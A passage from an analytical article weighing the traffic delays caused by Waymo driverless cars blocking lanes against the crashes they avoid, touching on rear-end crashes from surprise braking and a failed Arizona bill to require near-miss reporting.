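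Such incidents may well be a tiny fraction of Waymo's rides, as the company told CNN, but that fraction doesn't measure the harm to other drivers. If one ride in 10,000 blocked a lane in this way, California's 51,000 driverless rides a day would cause about five blockages and delay about 750 people.

The delay still has to be weighed against the crashes avoided. If each ride involves five miles of driving, 10,000 rides cover 50,000 miles. At the rates Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have about 0.20 reportable crashes over that distance and Waymo about 0.06. The 12.5 hours of delay would then come with 0.14 fewer crashes, which is about 90 hours of other people's time per crash avoided. Most people would probably accept that much delay to avoid a crash that injures someone, but fewer would to avoid a bent bumper. Crashes also block roads, so the net delay per crash avoided is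 less than 90 hours.

On current evidence, awareness violations do not come close to cancelling Waymo's safety advantage on surface streets. This conclusion doesn't extend to other companies, whose mileage is mostly unpublished, or to freeways, where a late response at high speed could do far more damage. The violations may still cause harm. Rear-end crashes are now the largest group of Waymo's injury crashes, and if surprise braking causes even one in ten of them, better awareness of the driver behind would prevent more injury crashes than eliminating the two remaining single-vehicle ones.

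Near-misses would provide much better evidence than crashes, because there are far more of them and they include the cases in which the other driver braked in time. Arizona lawmakers proposed a bill in 2026 that would have required companies to report near-misses to regulators, but Maxwell notes that it failed to advance.
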